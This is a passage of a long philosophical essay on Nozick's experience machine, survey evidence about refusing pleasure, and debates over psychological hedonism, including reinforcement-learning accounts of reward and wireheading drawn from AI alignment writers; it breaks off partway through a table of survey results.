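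Nozick gave three reasons for refusing to plug in. People want to do certain things, and not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, and the question of whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave or kind has no answer. Finally, the tank confines them to a world no deeper than what human beings can construct. Nozick then imagined further machines to meet these objections. A transformation machine would turn people into whoever they wished to be, and a result machine would bring about in the world whatever they would have achieved. It disturbed him that all these machines would live people's lives for them. He suggested that people may want to live their own lives, in contact with reality.

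In Nozick's 1989 version, the choice is for the rest of one's life. He also described a case without a machine, in which a man is happy because he believes that critics admire his work, his partner is faithful and his children love him, but they are all pretending and he never finds out. Few people would want such a life for their children. Nozick also thought that most people would rather have happiness that grows over a lifetime than the same total in decline, and would give up some of the total to get it, though he allowed that a vastly greater total might change their minds. Happiness on the drip would start at its maximum and never grow.

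### A simulated life or bare pleasure

A woman in Nozick's machine would believe she had friends, a job and a half-written novel, whereas the drip would only make her feel wonderful. Muehlhauser's variation in *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* is closer to the drip. Scientists hook you up to a machine that gives you maximal pleasure for an abnormally long life, then launch you into deep space so that nobody can ever interfere. One reader objected that the word "machine" makes people picture a morphine pump. Another said he would accept a private simulated world with himself in charge, but doubted that any device without variety could deliver maximal pleasure.

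Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, asked people at a Chinese university about a scenario very like Marcus's. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, every sentient being in the scenario is connected to a machine that gives a constant high like that of heroin, with no virtual reality. Only 5.3% said this was a good future that we should desire to achieve. None of the surveys of Nozick's machine described below found so little support for plugging in. But Inglis asked about the future of the whole world, which invites a moral judgement, whereas Nozick asked about one person's life. The gap may therefore overstate how much worse people find bare pleasure than the experiences Nozick's machine offers.

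The drip is easier to accept than the experience machine in one respect, because it doesn't have to deceive anyone. A man on the drip could know where he is and who is sitting beside him. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven tested a milder version of this idea in 2018 by replacing the machine with a pill. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29% of their participants accepted the machine and 53% accepted the pill, which changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world. People seem to object less to chemical pleasure when they can take it and get on with their lives, which the drip would probably prevent. Most of what people dislike about the drip may be the loss of activity and company, which can happen without any false beliefs.

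### Starting inside the machine

Philosophers long regarded Nozick's argument as decisive against the view that only our experiences make our lives go well. Dan Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, lists 28 scholars who treat it that way. When Weijers gave Nozick's original story to 79 first-year students of marketing and philosophy, 66 chose reality, as Nozick had predicted, and 13, or 16%, chose the machine. Nozick's explanation for why people choose reality was harder to check.

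In 1994 Adam Kolber suggested asking people whether they would leave an experience machine they were already in. Felipe De Brigard later put this question to 72 American undergraduates, 24 for each version of the story. In the story, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door and apologises because your brain has been plugged into an experience machine all your life. You may go back to your real life or stay connected. *a response to experience machine* (2022) reproduces a wording in which he also promises to remove all memory of the conversation if you stay.

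In one version, life outside was a cell in a maximum-security prison, and 87% chose to stay in the machine. In another, it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and 50% stayed. In a separate test, the visitor said only that life outside was nothing like the life participants had known, and 59% stayed. De Brigard concluded that people don't want to abandon the life they have been living, whether it is virtual or real. Psychologists call this status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are.

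Summaries of this study can mislead. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that 13% chose reality when they imagined starting inside the machine, compared with a large majority in the usual story. That figure comes only from the prison version, where three of 24 students chose reality. Almost anyone might prefer a pleasant illusion to prison, even someone who cares a great deal about reality. The other versions are better evidence, and in those the students split roughly evenly.

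De Brigard's design is also biased, because the machine is now the familiar option. Weijers tried to avoid favouring either option by asking students about a stranger called Boris. Boris has just learned that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, with nearly all his best experiences in the machine and nearly all his worst outside it. He must now choose one or the other permanently, and he won't remember choosing. The students had to say what was best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects on his family and society. Just under 55% chose the machine.

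Weijers (2018) later repeated the experiment with adults in the surveys presented in *Experience Machine Experiments*. One group of 140 Americans, recruited online, imagined that they had already tried a machine and knew that it worked. Life inside it was vastly more enjoyable and free of illness, but they would meet no real people there. Of this group, 42% thought it best for themselves to accept a permanent place. The share was 68% among another 101 people, who were told that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own.

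In 2018 Guido Löhr gave philosophers several versions of the thought experiment and found their answers only slightly more consistent than other people's, despite their greater practice with odd cases. Some also ignored the rules. One refused the machine because "I cannot ignore my husband and son", although the scenario asks people to set such duties aside. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had imagined the scenario incorrectly in some way, compared with 39% of the other people who chose reality.

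### How much of the refusal can bias explain?

If attachment to their present life fully explained people's choices, reversing the scenario should have reversed the results. About 84% chose reality when they started there, so about 84% should have chosen the machine when they started inside it. In the version that described life outside only as different, 59% chose the machine. The midpoint between the 84% who chose reality from outside and the 41% who chose it from inside is about 62%, a very crude estimate of how many would choose reality if neither life were familiar. The two groups of students came from different studies, and De Brigard's group was small.

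The steps between Nozick's story and Boris's give another estimate of the effect of status quo bias. According to Weijers, clearing away distracting details raised support for the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and dividing the stranger's past equally between machine and reality added another 12. The last step is the most direct test of the bias, though people also learn from it that Boris's real life has been unusually bleak. If the switch to a stranger raised support only by weakening attachment to the present, the bias accounts for at most 24 points. Adding 24 to the 16% who accepted Nozick's machine gives 40%, so about 60% would still refuse.

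Distrust of the machine is harder to measure. Weijers judged from the students' written reasons that 34% of those who refused had resisted the terms of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 10% had imagined things that weren't in it, such as something sinister about the machine. These two groups make up about 29 of the 66 who refused. Without them, 37 of the remaining 50 students refused, or 74%. If all 29 would have plugged in once reassured, 42 students would have accepted and 37 refused. Distrust could therefore explain the whole majority, but only if almost none of the distrustful students had any other objection. The later online survey is evidence against this, because 58% still refused when asked to imagine that they had already tried the machine and enjoyed it.

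Some of the classification is also doubtful. Weijers attributed the answer that the machine is "scary or unnatural" to an overactive imagination, but artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for staying out, so it would be unfair to dismiss that answer as a misunderstanding.

In Hindriks and Douven's comparison, 24 points more people accept a pill than the machine. Disgust at tanks and electrodes may explain the difference, but it could equally be that people care about staying in the real world with their real friends, which the pill allows. The comparison changes both the apparatus and the contact with reality, so it doesn't show which of them matters. Nozick's deceived husband and father is a clearer case, because nothing about his surroundings is disgusting and most people still wouldn't want his life.

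The largest effect in the online surveys came from family and friends. Acceptance rose by 26 points when they were gone, even though Weijers had told people in both surveys to ignore the effects on others. Duty may be part of the reason, since people often fail to set aside a concern when told to. Loneliness may be another, and a person who cared only for pleasure would also find a world without family and friends less attractive. But people may also value reality mostly because of the people in it. Weijers suggests that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable. If so, much of the "contact with reality" that people want is contact with other people, which the drip would also take away.

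A defender of the argument from behaviour may reply that none of this matters, because talk is cheap. A reader of *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* called what people say they would do "next to worthless", pointed to the pull of the game World of Warcraft, and predicted that if the experience machine existed the streets would be empty. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, which still explains refusal by status quo bias and now also by risk aversion, mentions users of the virtual world Second Life who find meaning there. Both examples involve real behaviour. But players of these games meet other real people in them, and they can log out for dinner. Nozick had no objection to short visits to the machine, and a fondness for visiting is poor evidence that someone would move in for ever. (How far hypothetical answers can serve as test data is a question for a later section.)

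### A smaller aversion is still an aversion

Even if the critics are right that only half of people would refuse an undistorted machine, the other half don't necessarily care only about pleasure. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that many of them may think reality matters in itself but a great deal of pleasure matters more. Someone with a life of pain and loneliness could value reality and still plug in.

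A small calculation makes this clearer. Let a person score a life by

score = pleasure + *w* × contact with reality,

where contact is 1 for a real life and 0 for the machine, and *w* is the weight the person gives it. Suppose that real life gives a pleasure of 5 and the machine gives 9. Anyone with a *w* below 4 will plug in, but only people with a *w* of exactly 0 care about pleasure alone. A person who plugs in might have either kind of *w*. A person who understands the offer and still refuses must care about something besides their own pleasure, unless the refusal itself is a way of avoiding something unpleasant, such as the fear of going in.

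De Brigard's results fit the mixed view quite well. Many more students stayed in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco, so pleasure clearly mattered to them. Yet half turned down Monaco, where they would presumably have enjoyed themselves more, perhaps because they were attached to their friends or to the life they knew. De Brigard's explanation counts against the claim that people care about *reality*, but it doesn't support the claim that they care only about pleasure, because someone who prefers a familiar life to a more pleasant one cares about something besides pleasure. To call that preference a bias, a defender of the pleasure-only view has to show that the students would disown it on reflection.

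The mixed view still leaves the defender an argument, because premise 4 puts no limit on how pleasant the drip is. In the formula, someone with a *w* of 20 refuses the machine at 9 and accepts it at 30. If everything people value can be traded for pleasure at some fixed rate, they will choose a sufficiently pleasant drip even though premise 1 is strictly false. They can resist only if extra pleasure counts for less and less, or if they won't trade some things at all. Nearly all of Inglis's participants rejected a constant, heroin-like high, which suggests that many people do resist. But they were judging a whole world, and they may not have imagined the pleasure at full strength.

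### Two lives that feel the same

To test whether reality matters apart from pleasure, Cosker-Rowland rewrote Weijers's story so that Boris would be equally happy in the machine and in reality, and put it to 81 people recruited online. Seventy-three (90%) said the real life was best for him. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine safer or more pleasant.

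People couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a mistake serious enough to undermine the study. But Cosker-Rowland asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. The more serious problem is that people gave up nothing by choosing reality. Even someone who is 95% sure that only pleasure matters should choose the real life, in case he is wrong. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) call this the freebie problem. The 90% figure therefore doesn't measure how much people care about reality, and a few of those people may have chosen it just in case it mattered.

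Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, recommends comparing two lives rather than asking people which they would choose. The lives feel exactly the same from the inside, but one is lived in the real world and the other in a machine. If pleasure and pain are all that make a life good or bad for the person living it, the two lives must be equally good for that person. But the real life seems better, so Lin concludes that we have some reason, though not a decisive one, to reject the view that only pleasure counts.

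This argument avoids many of the earlier difficulties. It doesn't require anyone to abandon a familiar life, or depend on whether anyone would actually plug in. It also seems less exposed to the freebie problem than Cosker-Rowland's survey. The man who is 95% sure that only pleasure matters would take the real life as insurance, but if asked which life was better, he would say they were probably equal. However, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral judgements get mixed in. A novelist or scientist does other people some good in the real world but not in a tank, so we may admire the real life more and mistakenly conclude that it is better for the person who lives it.

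### What people want and what is good for them

Nozick's thought experiment is supposed to support two conclusions. The first is the psychological claim that people desire more than pleasure. The second is that more than pleasure contributes to their well-being, meaning how well their lives go for them. Either can be true without the other. A woman may badly want her grandchildren to prosper long after her death, but it is far from obvious that their prosperity will make her own life go better. Someone else might want only pleasure and be missing out on something of value.

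Even if reality matters in itself to most people, it doesn't follow that reality is good in itself, just as wealth isn't good in itself merely because most people value it. The usual argument for that further conclusion is an inference to the best explanation, which holds that reality matters to most people because it really is valuable. Weijers and Nicholls deny that the vast majority prefer reality once irrelevant factors are removed from the scenario, and think that status quo bias explains much of the preference that remains. But a substantial minority who knowingly turn pleasure down would be enough to show that not everyone desires only pleasure.

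The two conclusions are more closely linked if a person's good consists in getting what they desire. On that theory, the machine is bad for people who want a real life and good for those who would rather be in it. Nozick explicitly refused to rest his case on this theory. He held that connection to reality is important "whether or not we desire it", and that people desire it because it is important. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, also questions whether desire theories escape the thought experiment as easily as philosophers usually suppose.

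In *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, a project with Lukas Bolte, Arrieta Zefferino studied views of well-being without using an experience machine. Participants chose on behalf of others in cases where what a person believes differs from what is true. About 42% treated the person's welfare as independent of their beliefs, 22% as depending only on their beliefs, and 29% as depending on both. At least seven in ten therefore gave some weight to facts the person would never learn. Neither attachment to one's own present life nor disgust at electrodes can easily explain this. Still, it is evidence of what people *think* is good for others, and they could be wrong.

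Matthew Silverstein argues that pleasure shaped people's desire for reality, a claim that the next section examines. Lin replies that this wouldn't make pleasure the only good, even if it were true. Similarly, evolution may have given people many of their values because those values helped their ancestors to reproduce, but that doesn't make reproduction the only thing worth having.

The argument from behaviour is about what people prefer, so the psychological conclusion is the important one for it. The surveys count against the argument to the extent that they show informed people refusing a more pleasant life. Lin's comparison deliberately leaves aside what people want, so on its own it can't refute a claim about their hidden preferences. Likewise, what people want doesn't by itself settle what is good for them. If pleasure were the only thing that is good for anyone, the drip might be the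 best life available even to people who correctly say they don't want it.

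## A drug that feels like success: is pleasure the aim of a choice, or what trained it?

Nozick's machine offers a whole life of pleasant experiences, so people can refuse it for many reasons. A smaller offer makes the issue easier to see. Suppose a mathematician has worked for years on a famous unsolved problem, and someone offers her a drug that will give her exactly the feeling of having solved it. She would probably refuse. If she has been working for pleasure, her refusal is puzzling, because the drug would give it to her right away.

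The example comes from the discussion under *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a 2025 post by Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems that learn somewhat like brains. A reader observed that people cheat their own reward systems in some ways but not in others, and asked what kind of learning could produce a creature that refuses the drug. The answer matters for premise 1, that ordinary choices follow pleasure, because two mechanisms could produce that pattern. People may aim at pleasure and choose whatever they expect to supply it. Or they may have learned from past pleasure to want particular things, such as peaches or proofs, for their own sake. The way they shop, eat and work would look much the same either way, but a person who aims only at pleasure ought to take the drug once she is sure it works.

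Byrnes answered the reader by varying the offer. He guessed that a proof isn't a basic reward for human brains in the way food is, and that mathematicians want one because it satisfies curiosity and wins admiration. If he promised a mathematician a pill that would lead to a huge dose of both, but not to a solution of this problem, she would assume that she was going to solve some other problem and accept. She would refuse a false memory of the proof. She would also refuse the good feeling alone, with no insight and no admirers, after asking whether he meant something like cocaine. At least some mathematicians would accept if he offered to tell them the solution in secret so that they could take the credit.

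Nobody has put these offers to real mathematicians, but the guesses are believable. A hedonist can easily explain why a mathematician would turn down stolen credit, since the mathematician might feel like a fraud for the rest of her life. It is harder to explain why she would turn down the feeling alone, which includes no such discomfort.

The same reader suggested another case. A person has to press one of two buttons. Both make a rabbit disappear, one painlessly and one painfully, and both come with a pill that erases the memory. The person will feel the same afterwards whichever button they press, yet nearly everyone would choose the painless one. A hedonist will say that the thought of the rabbit's pain is unpleasant now. That may be true, but it changes the theory from one about expected pleasure to one about present pleasure. The philosopher G. E. Moore distinguished the pleasure someone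 already feels when thinking about a thing from the thought of pleasure to come. If people choose whatever is most pleasant to think about when they choose, most will refuse the drip, because they find the thought of it repellent. The argument from behaviour works only if people aim at the pleasure they expect to get.

### The case for pleasure as the aim

Psychological hedonism is the view that pleasure is all that people ultimately want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says such views were especially prominent in the psychology, economics and philosophy of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Heathwood (2007), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, treats psychological hedonism as a claim about how minds actually work, one that few of its supporters would want to call true by definition. So cases like the mathematician's could count against it.

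In 1990 the philosopher Carolyn Morillo used brain research to support the view. Food, company and a finished proof have little in common, but on her account each can set off a reward event in the brain, and this event is what gets people to act. She concluded that it is also what they ultimately want, and that they want other things because those things lead to it. If so, the mathematician wants the reward event, which she has learned to seek in proofs, and the drug would give it to her directly.

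One difficulty is that liking and wanting can occur separately in the brain, so the pleasure and the push to act may not be a single event. Also, even if everything people want works through one event, that event needn't be what they want. A library scans every book it lends, for example, but people don't borrow books in order to have them scanned.

Morillo's view also needs an explanation of why people refuse the drip. A participant in one of the forum debates about it proposed that they don't conceive of their own "reward button" properly. The participant had in mind a learning machine that is first rewarded for doing what people ask, and so comes to regard doing what people ask as the reward. It then judges every new idea by that standard, so it immediately rejects the idea of pressing the button and never discovers that doing so would bring more reward. People would refuse the drip for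 the same reason.

This is a good explanation of how a refusal could last, but it doesn't show that the refusal is a mistake, because it assumes that the button was the right target all along. The mathematician has no false belief to correct, since she knows that the drug produces the feeling without producing a proof.

Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist, has a more flexible version. In *Human preferences as RL critic values*, Herd suggests that human values are learned estimates of future reward, even for something as abstract as freedom. In a later exchange, Herd argued that people do pursue reward but are bad at it. They picture a few vivid outcomes and roughly average how good those seem, so one image of a grieving family can outweigh decades of bliss in Nozick's machine. Herd expects better reasoners to pursue future reward more accurately. Another participant replied that plenty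 of very capable people choose against reward when it conflicts with what they hold most dear. The participant also argued that someone who gives up pleasure for thirty years to enjoy a longer old age is working for a distant future self, which shows that she can be moved by something other than her pleasure at the moment. She could use the same ability to work for her children or for mathematics.

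Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, gives hedonists a way to accept the refusal as sincere. He thinks well-being consists only of happiness, but he grants that people care about more than their own experiences. To explain why, he draws on the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. A desire grows stronger when acting on it brings happiness and weakens when acting on it brings unhappiness, so after many years a person has mostly kept the desires that brought happiness. Someone might take up philosophy because it is enjoyable and end up wanting to do it for its own sake. The desire for contact with reality could have the same history, since people who check facts, such as whether ice will hold their weight, tend to be happier than people who don't. Nozick's machine is a rare case in which this desire no longer serves happiness, but people still have the desire when they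 consider the machine.

Silverstein also imagines tobacco companies adding a chemical to cigarettes that makes everyone crave smoking for its own sake. They don't enjoy smoking, yet they all turn down a cure. Few readers would conclude that smoking is good for these people, so the story illustrates how what people want can differ from what is good for them.

However, Silverstein's account undermines the argument from behaviour. It explains how the mathematician came to want a proof for its own sake, so it implies that she does. The people in the cigarette story want something that gives them no pleasure, which is impossible if psychological hedonism is true. (Silverstein mentions the objection that such a world is psychologically impossible.) A hedonist who adopts this account can still claim that pleasure produced people's desires, but not that they desire only pleasure.

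### Wanting the thing itself

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, gave a famous reply to psychological hedonism in sermons published in 1726. He argued that getting what you want is pleasant only because you already wanted it. Someone with no interest in mathematics would feel little on proving the conjecture, so the mathematician's thrill depends on her desire for the proof. The drug imitates that thrill, which exists because she cares about something other than pleasure.

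Butler's point doesn't apply to every pleasure. A newborn enjoys sugar without having wanted any. And Silverstein could trace the mathematician's desire back to simpler pleasures, such as a child's delight at finishing a jigsaw. But Butler does show that even if pleasure regularly follows success, that is no evidence that pleasure was the aim.

In their 1998 book *Unto Others*, Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson made an evolutionary argument against hedonism, which Garson (2016) sets out in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*. Parents could have evolved to look after their children because they had a basic desire for the child's welfare, or because they desired their own pleasure and enjoyed the child's welfare. Both designs use beliefs and desires, so both were probably available to our ancestors, and neither should burn many more calories than the other. But the hedonist design can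 fail in an extra way. If looking after the baby stops being pleasant, or the parent stops believing that it will be, the baby goes hungry.

The philosopher Stephen Stich replied that the belief might be so fixed that no evidence could dislodge it, in which case the hedonist would be just as reliable. Garson answers that the hedonist design still has more parts that could fail to develop, and that small differences can matter over many generations. Even so, the argument gives only modest support, because evolution often produces clumsy designs. It also applies to the drip, since a hedonist parent who believed the drip worked would leave the child for it, while a parent who cared about the child directly would have a reason to stay.

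Psychologists have tried to separate these motives in the laboratory. In 1981 Daniel Batson and colleagues had 44 women students watch another student, Elaine, apparently receive electric shocks. Elaine was an actress on videotape. Each student could volunteer to take the remaining shocks herself. Some would have to watch all ten rounds if they didn't volunteer, while others could leave after two. The experimenters also gave each student a questionnaire that made Elaine seem either very similar to her or very different, expecting similarity to increase sympathy.

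| | Volunteered when leaving was hard | Volunteered when leaving was easy |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed unlike the student | 7 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Elaine seemed like the student | 9 of 11 | 10 of 11 |

Students who mainly wanted to stop feeling bad should have left when they could, and most of those who had little in common with Elaine did. Those who had more in common with her volunteered anyway. But the groups were tiny, and students who left would still have their memories and guilt, so perhaps the sympathetic ones volunteered because they expected to feel worse if they left. Batson's group spent years testing explanations of this kind and found evidence against most of them. Sober and Wilson, though, doubted that experiments could settle the matter, because a hedonist can always propose another anticipated feeling. Nobody has run a clean test. It would offer students a pill that removed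 all guilt and memory, much like the mathematician's drug, and see whether they took it and left.

In *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, Muehlhauser tries to avoid this stalemate in two steps. He first discusses the pleasure machine, which most people refuse. Since people could be wrong about their own desires, he then turns to the brain. Besides the usual evidence on liking and wanting, he cites a 2009 experiment on rats, which normally find very concentrated salt disgusting. When researchers deprived rats of salt for the first time in their lives, the rats' brains showed signs of wanting the concentrated salt the first time they encountered it while deprived, although they had never enjoyed it. An animal can therefore want something without having enjoyed it before.

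The reader who doubted people's claims to want other things suspected that they really want a dopamine hit, and that a proper machine would stimulate wanting and learning as well as liking. But on that view, people are after something other than pleasure. Garson makes a better objection. According to Berridge, whom he consulted, there seems to be no well-documented person who strongly wants something while believing it will bring no pleasure at all. Some Parkinson's patients compulsively take more medication than they need without greatly enjoying it, but that is not the same as expecting no pleasure. The addicts who worked for doses of morphine that they rated at zero come closer, though their ratings describe how the drug felt, not what they expected.

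The philosopher Timothy Schroeder, partly in work with Nomy Arpaly, uses the same kind of brain research as Morillo but reaches the opposite conclusion. On their theory, wanting something for its own sake means having a reward system that treats it as a reward. A father wants his daughter to be well if the news that she is well sets off the learning signal in his brain. The signal makes her health something he wants, but he doesn't want the signal itself. Schroeder thinks that pleasure registers how well a person's desires are being met, compared with what they expected. The drug would then increase the person's pleasure without meeting their desires any better.

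### How reward can train a choice without being its aim

Garson proposes that two different theories are called hedonism. According to the usual one, people want other things only because they believe those things will bring pleasure. According to the one Garson defends, people can want anything for its own sake, but a basic desire lasts only if it is actually connected with pleasure. That pleasure can come from imagining the thing, so a monk may want sex all his life because he enjoys thinking about it. On this view, Butler can be right that people want things other than pleasure for their own sake, and Jeremy Bentham, who called pain and pleasure our "sovereign masters", can still be right that pleasure sustains those desires.

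The update rule from the massage example shows how this could work. With *V* for the estimate, *r* for the reward and α for the speed of learning, the rule is

V ← V + α(r − V).

Suppose a learner values solving problems at 6. Solving them brings a reward of 6, so this estimate doesn't change. The learner has never tried the drug and values it at 0, though its true reward is 10. α is 0.5. The learner always picks the option with the higher *V*, so it will always pick problems. Its estimate for the drug is 10 points too low and stays there, because only trying the drug could correct it.

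Now someone forces the drug on it.

| | V for solving problems | V for the drug | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any trial | 6 | 0 | problems |
| After one forced trial | 6 | 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5 | problems |
| After two forced trials | 6 | 5 + 0.5 × (10 − 5) = 7.5 | the drug |

After the first dose, the learner would still go back to its problems, but after the second it would choose the drug freely, and each further dose would push its estimate closer to 10. A slower learner, with α at 0.1, would need nine forced doses. A learner that took the drug at random once in every twenty choices would not need to be forced, and would take its second dose at the fortieth choice on average.

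The learner uses the reward *r* only in the learning step, and chooses by comparing one *V* with another. A hedonist may object that *V* is by definition a prediction of reward, so a learner that picks the highest *V* is trying to get the most reward and has merely underrated the drug.

One way to decide is to tell the learner the truth about the drug. If it aims at reward and believes what it hears, it should raise its estimate to 10 and take the drug without having tried it. The mathematician believes the truth about the drug and still refuses it. Byrnes describes the same thing in himself. He fully expects that if he had an electrode in the right part of his brain, stimulating it all day would feel extremely important, but knowing this doesn't make him crave the electrode. His case differs from the sushi example, in which the reader failed to foresee the pleasure.

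In an earlier essay, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes compares the learning rule to a dim-witted demon that edits a person's desires. When a reward is larger than expected, the rule makes whatever the person was thinking about more desirable. The reward signal itself may sometimes get the credit, but credit tends to go to whatever came just before the surprise, and the signal arrives too late for that. Learning also stops once something predicts the reward. A child learns early that sweets bring a certain reward. Years later she reads that a certain pattern of activity in her brain predicts it too, but by then *V* for sweets already equals *r*, so there is no prediction error to make the brain activity attractive. Byrnes concludes that almost everyone has a weak drive to wirehead, meaning that they would like more reward if other things were equal, but that hardly anyone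 cares about reward alone.

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued along similar lines in 2022 that a trained learner does not try to maximise reward. When someone enjoys a pizza with friends, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as "the shop is nearby", and few of those thoughts are about reward. Turner was mainly discussing learning programs that don't plan ahead, so his argument doesn't automatically apply to people. He also conceded that, unless they were really hungry, most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over a pizza that gave them no pleasure.

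That concession deserves more weight than it usually gets. In *Self-dialogue*, an imaginary debate about AI, the pessimist describes a machine that gives you a delicious cookie whenever something random happens, such as a cloud passing overhead. You don't come to love clouds, because you want the cookies. If you could open the machine and take them, you would never think about clouds again. People do look past whatever happens to trigger a reward. With snacks, they may ultimately want the pleasure, but with proofs and children they seem to care about the proof or the child. So Premise 1, read as a claim about motive, may be nearly true of choosing lunch but false of choosing a career.

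*Two notions of a goal*, a forum essay, takes a position between Turner and the hedonists. It distinguishes the states a person tries to bring about from the measure by which they learn which states to pursue. A person may set out to prove a conjecture and study a new field as a means to that end. Reward is neither the end nor the means, but it is still a goal of a kind, because the brain keeps using it to grade options and to decide when something new is worth trying. This seems right, and it explains why the two sides so often argue about different things. The argument from behaviour works only if pleasure is what people are trying to bring about, and the brain's use of pleasure for grading doesn't establish that.

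### Before the drug and after it

The learner in the example prefers problems to the drug by 6 to 0 before the first dose, but prefers the drug by 7.5 to 6 after the second. It followed the same rule throughout, so neither preference is a malfunction. Likewise, most people's refusal of the drip and the craving they might feel after a week on it could both come from a healthy brain. Which of the two a person *really* prefers depends on when they are asked.

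There is a good case for asking afterwards. The learner's 0 reflected only a lack of experience, and only someone who has tried the drug knows what it is like. People often have good reason to trust their later selves. Byrnes mentions a woman who has always loved jazz but becomes depressed, puts on a record, feels nothing, and gives up trying. Suppose she recovers. Her estimate for jazz is now out of date, so she may turn down a concert she would love. A friend who drags her there does her a favour, and her opinion after the concert is more reliable than the one she had before it.

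The reason to ask beforehand is that the mathematician isn't ignorant in this way. She is judging the whole change, including that she would stop caring about mathematics. Byrnes wouldn't mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children, even though he presumably wouldn't mind once it had happened. Some people go further and change their rewards to suit their values. Alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and opioid addicts take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effect.

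Always trusting the later self would also commit us to far too many hidden preferences. We could replace the drug in the table with anything else that brings a reward of 10, such as counting floor tiles while a current runs through the brain. After two forced trials, the value of tile-counting would rise to 7.5, and the learner would prefer it to solving problems. If that shows what the learner secretly wanted all along, then everyone secretly wants whatever they could be trained to want, and we learn nothing about a particular person by saying they have a hidden preference.

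Always trusting the earlier self is no better, since the woman would then never go back to jazz. Her case probably differs from the drip because she can still compare. After the concert she can weigh jazz against a quiet evening and change her mind again, which nobody on a permanent drip could do. Someone who had been on the drip, come off it, and remembered both lives clearly would be a much better witness. Former heroin users are the nearest thing we have, and a recovered user who asks for naltrexone gives evidence against the drug. But heroin also brings withdrawal and often poverty. When a commenter told Herd that heroin would excite his reward system although he didn't prefer it, Herd replied that a person's estimate can include those consequences. The drip would have none of these consequences, so aversion to heroin is weaker evidence about the drip than it seems.

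### Choices that trial and error doesn't explain

People don't choose only by averaging past rewards, and neither do rats. In an experiment by the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson, which Garson describes, rats drank sugar water and became ill some hours later. They still went for the sugar water at the next opportunity, and stopped only after they had tasted it again and felt sick. This fits the simple rule, in which an estimate doesn't change until the next trial. Under that rule, the salt-deprived rats' estimate for salt should have stayed low until they had enjoyed some, but they wanted it straight away. Byrnes suggests that the brain learns to predict features of an outcome, such as "this will be salty", while older circuits set how much that feature is worth given the state of the body.

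If people had a built-in appetite for pleasure as such, a convincing description of the drip might be enough to make them want it, just as salt attracts a rat that has never liked it. Most people recoil from the description. This is some evidence that evolution gave us appetites for things like food and company but no general appetite for pleasure, though a description in words may be too weak to trigger such an appetite.

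The reader who invented the mathematician's drug drew a stronger conclusion: most of our learning must have come from evolution and culture, because no creature can learn by trial and error where every error is fatal. He thought that a creature trained only by its own rewards would get closer to wireheading as it got cleverer. It would first enjoy videos of its reward button, then care about the button, the wire behind it, and finally the circuit in its own head. He thought people stop short of the wire because they inherited their concern for the real world. Byrnes replied that evolution works partly through reward. Humans are born with a fear of heights, and learn from it how to behave near cliffs. Byrnes also thinks that people imitate others because they want to, which is why someone may take up skateboarding after a friend they admire does, but avoid it if someone they despise does it.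 Neither of them wants cocaine, which the reader takes as evidence that reinforcement learning is only part of what shapes people, and Byrnes takes as evidence that it doesn't make a creature want cocaine.

Which of them is right matters little for the argument from behaviour. If parents and teachers have already warned the learner about drugs, its first estimate might be −10 instead of 0. The refusal is then better informed, but three forced doses still produce the craving (the estimate rises to 0, then 5, then 7.5), so the learner's choices before and after the doses still conflict.

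Planning makes more difference, because a person who can think ahead can predict, without being forced to take the drug, that by the third day she would want nothing else. If pleasure is her aim, this is a reason to start today, but the mathematician who wants a proof will ask someone to lock the drug away.

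## Surveys that compare choices with expected happiness

Premise 1 could still be true as a description of behaviour. Even if the mathematician wants her proof for its own sake, people may nearly always choose whatever they expect to make them happier, so an observer could predict their choices from expected pleasure alone. Economists have a practical reason to check this, because many of them use happiness surveys to estimate what people want when there is no choice to observe, such as how much people living near an airport value quiet. That method works only if people generally choose what they think will make them happiest.

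### The same question asked two ways

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, surveyed 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a representative telephone survey of Americans, and 633 students at Cornell University. The researchers wrote 13 scenarios with two options each. One scenario offered a choice between a job paying $80,000 a year with time for about seven and a half hours of sleep and a job paying $140,000 with unusual hours and time for about six. Most participants said both which option they thought they would choose and which they thought would make them happier.

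"Happier" can mean several things, so the researchers varied the second question. Some people judged which option would make them more satisfied with life, others which would give them a happier life overall, and others which would make them feel happier in a typical week. About half the students in the main Cornell survey judged how they would feel in the few minutes after choosing.

Overall, people's two answers agreed 83% of the time. Szabó and Ujhelyi later used the method with low-income South Africans and found agreement of 84% to 90%, according to Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017), in *Would you choose to be happy?* But the average hides large differences between scenarios. These are some of the results for the Cornell students, leaving out those who expected to be equally happy either way:

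| Choice | Answers agreed | Main disagreement | Opposite disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | 95% | 3% happier with the apple, chose the orange | 2% |
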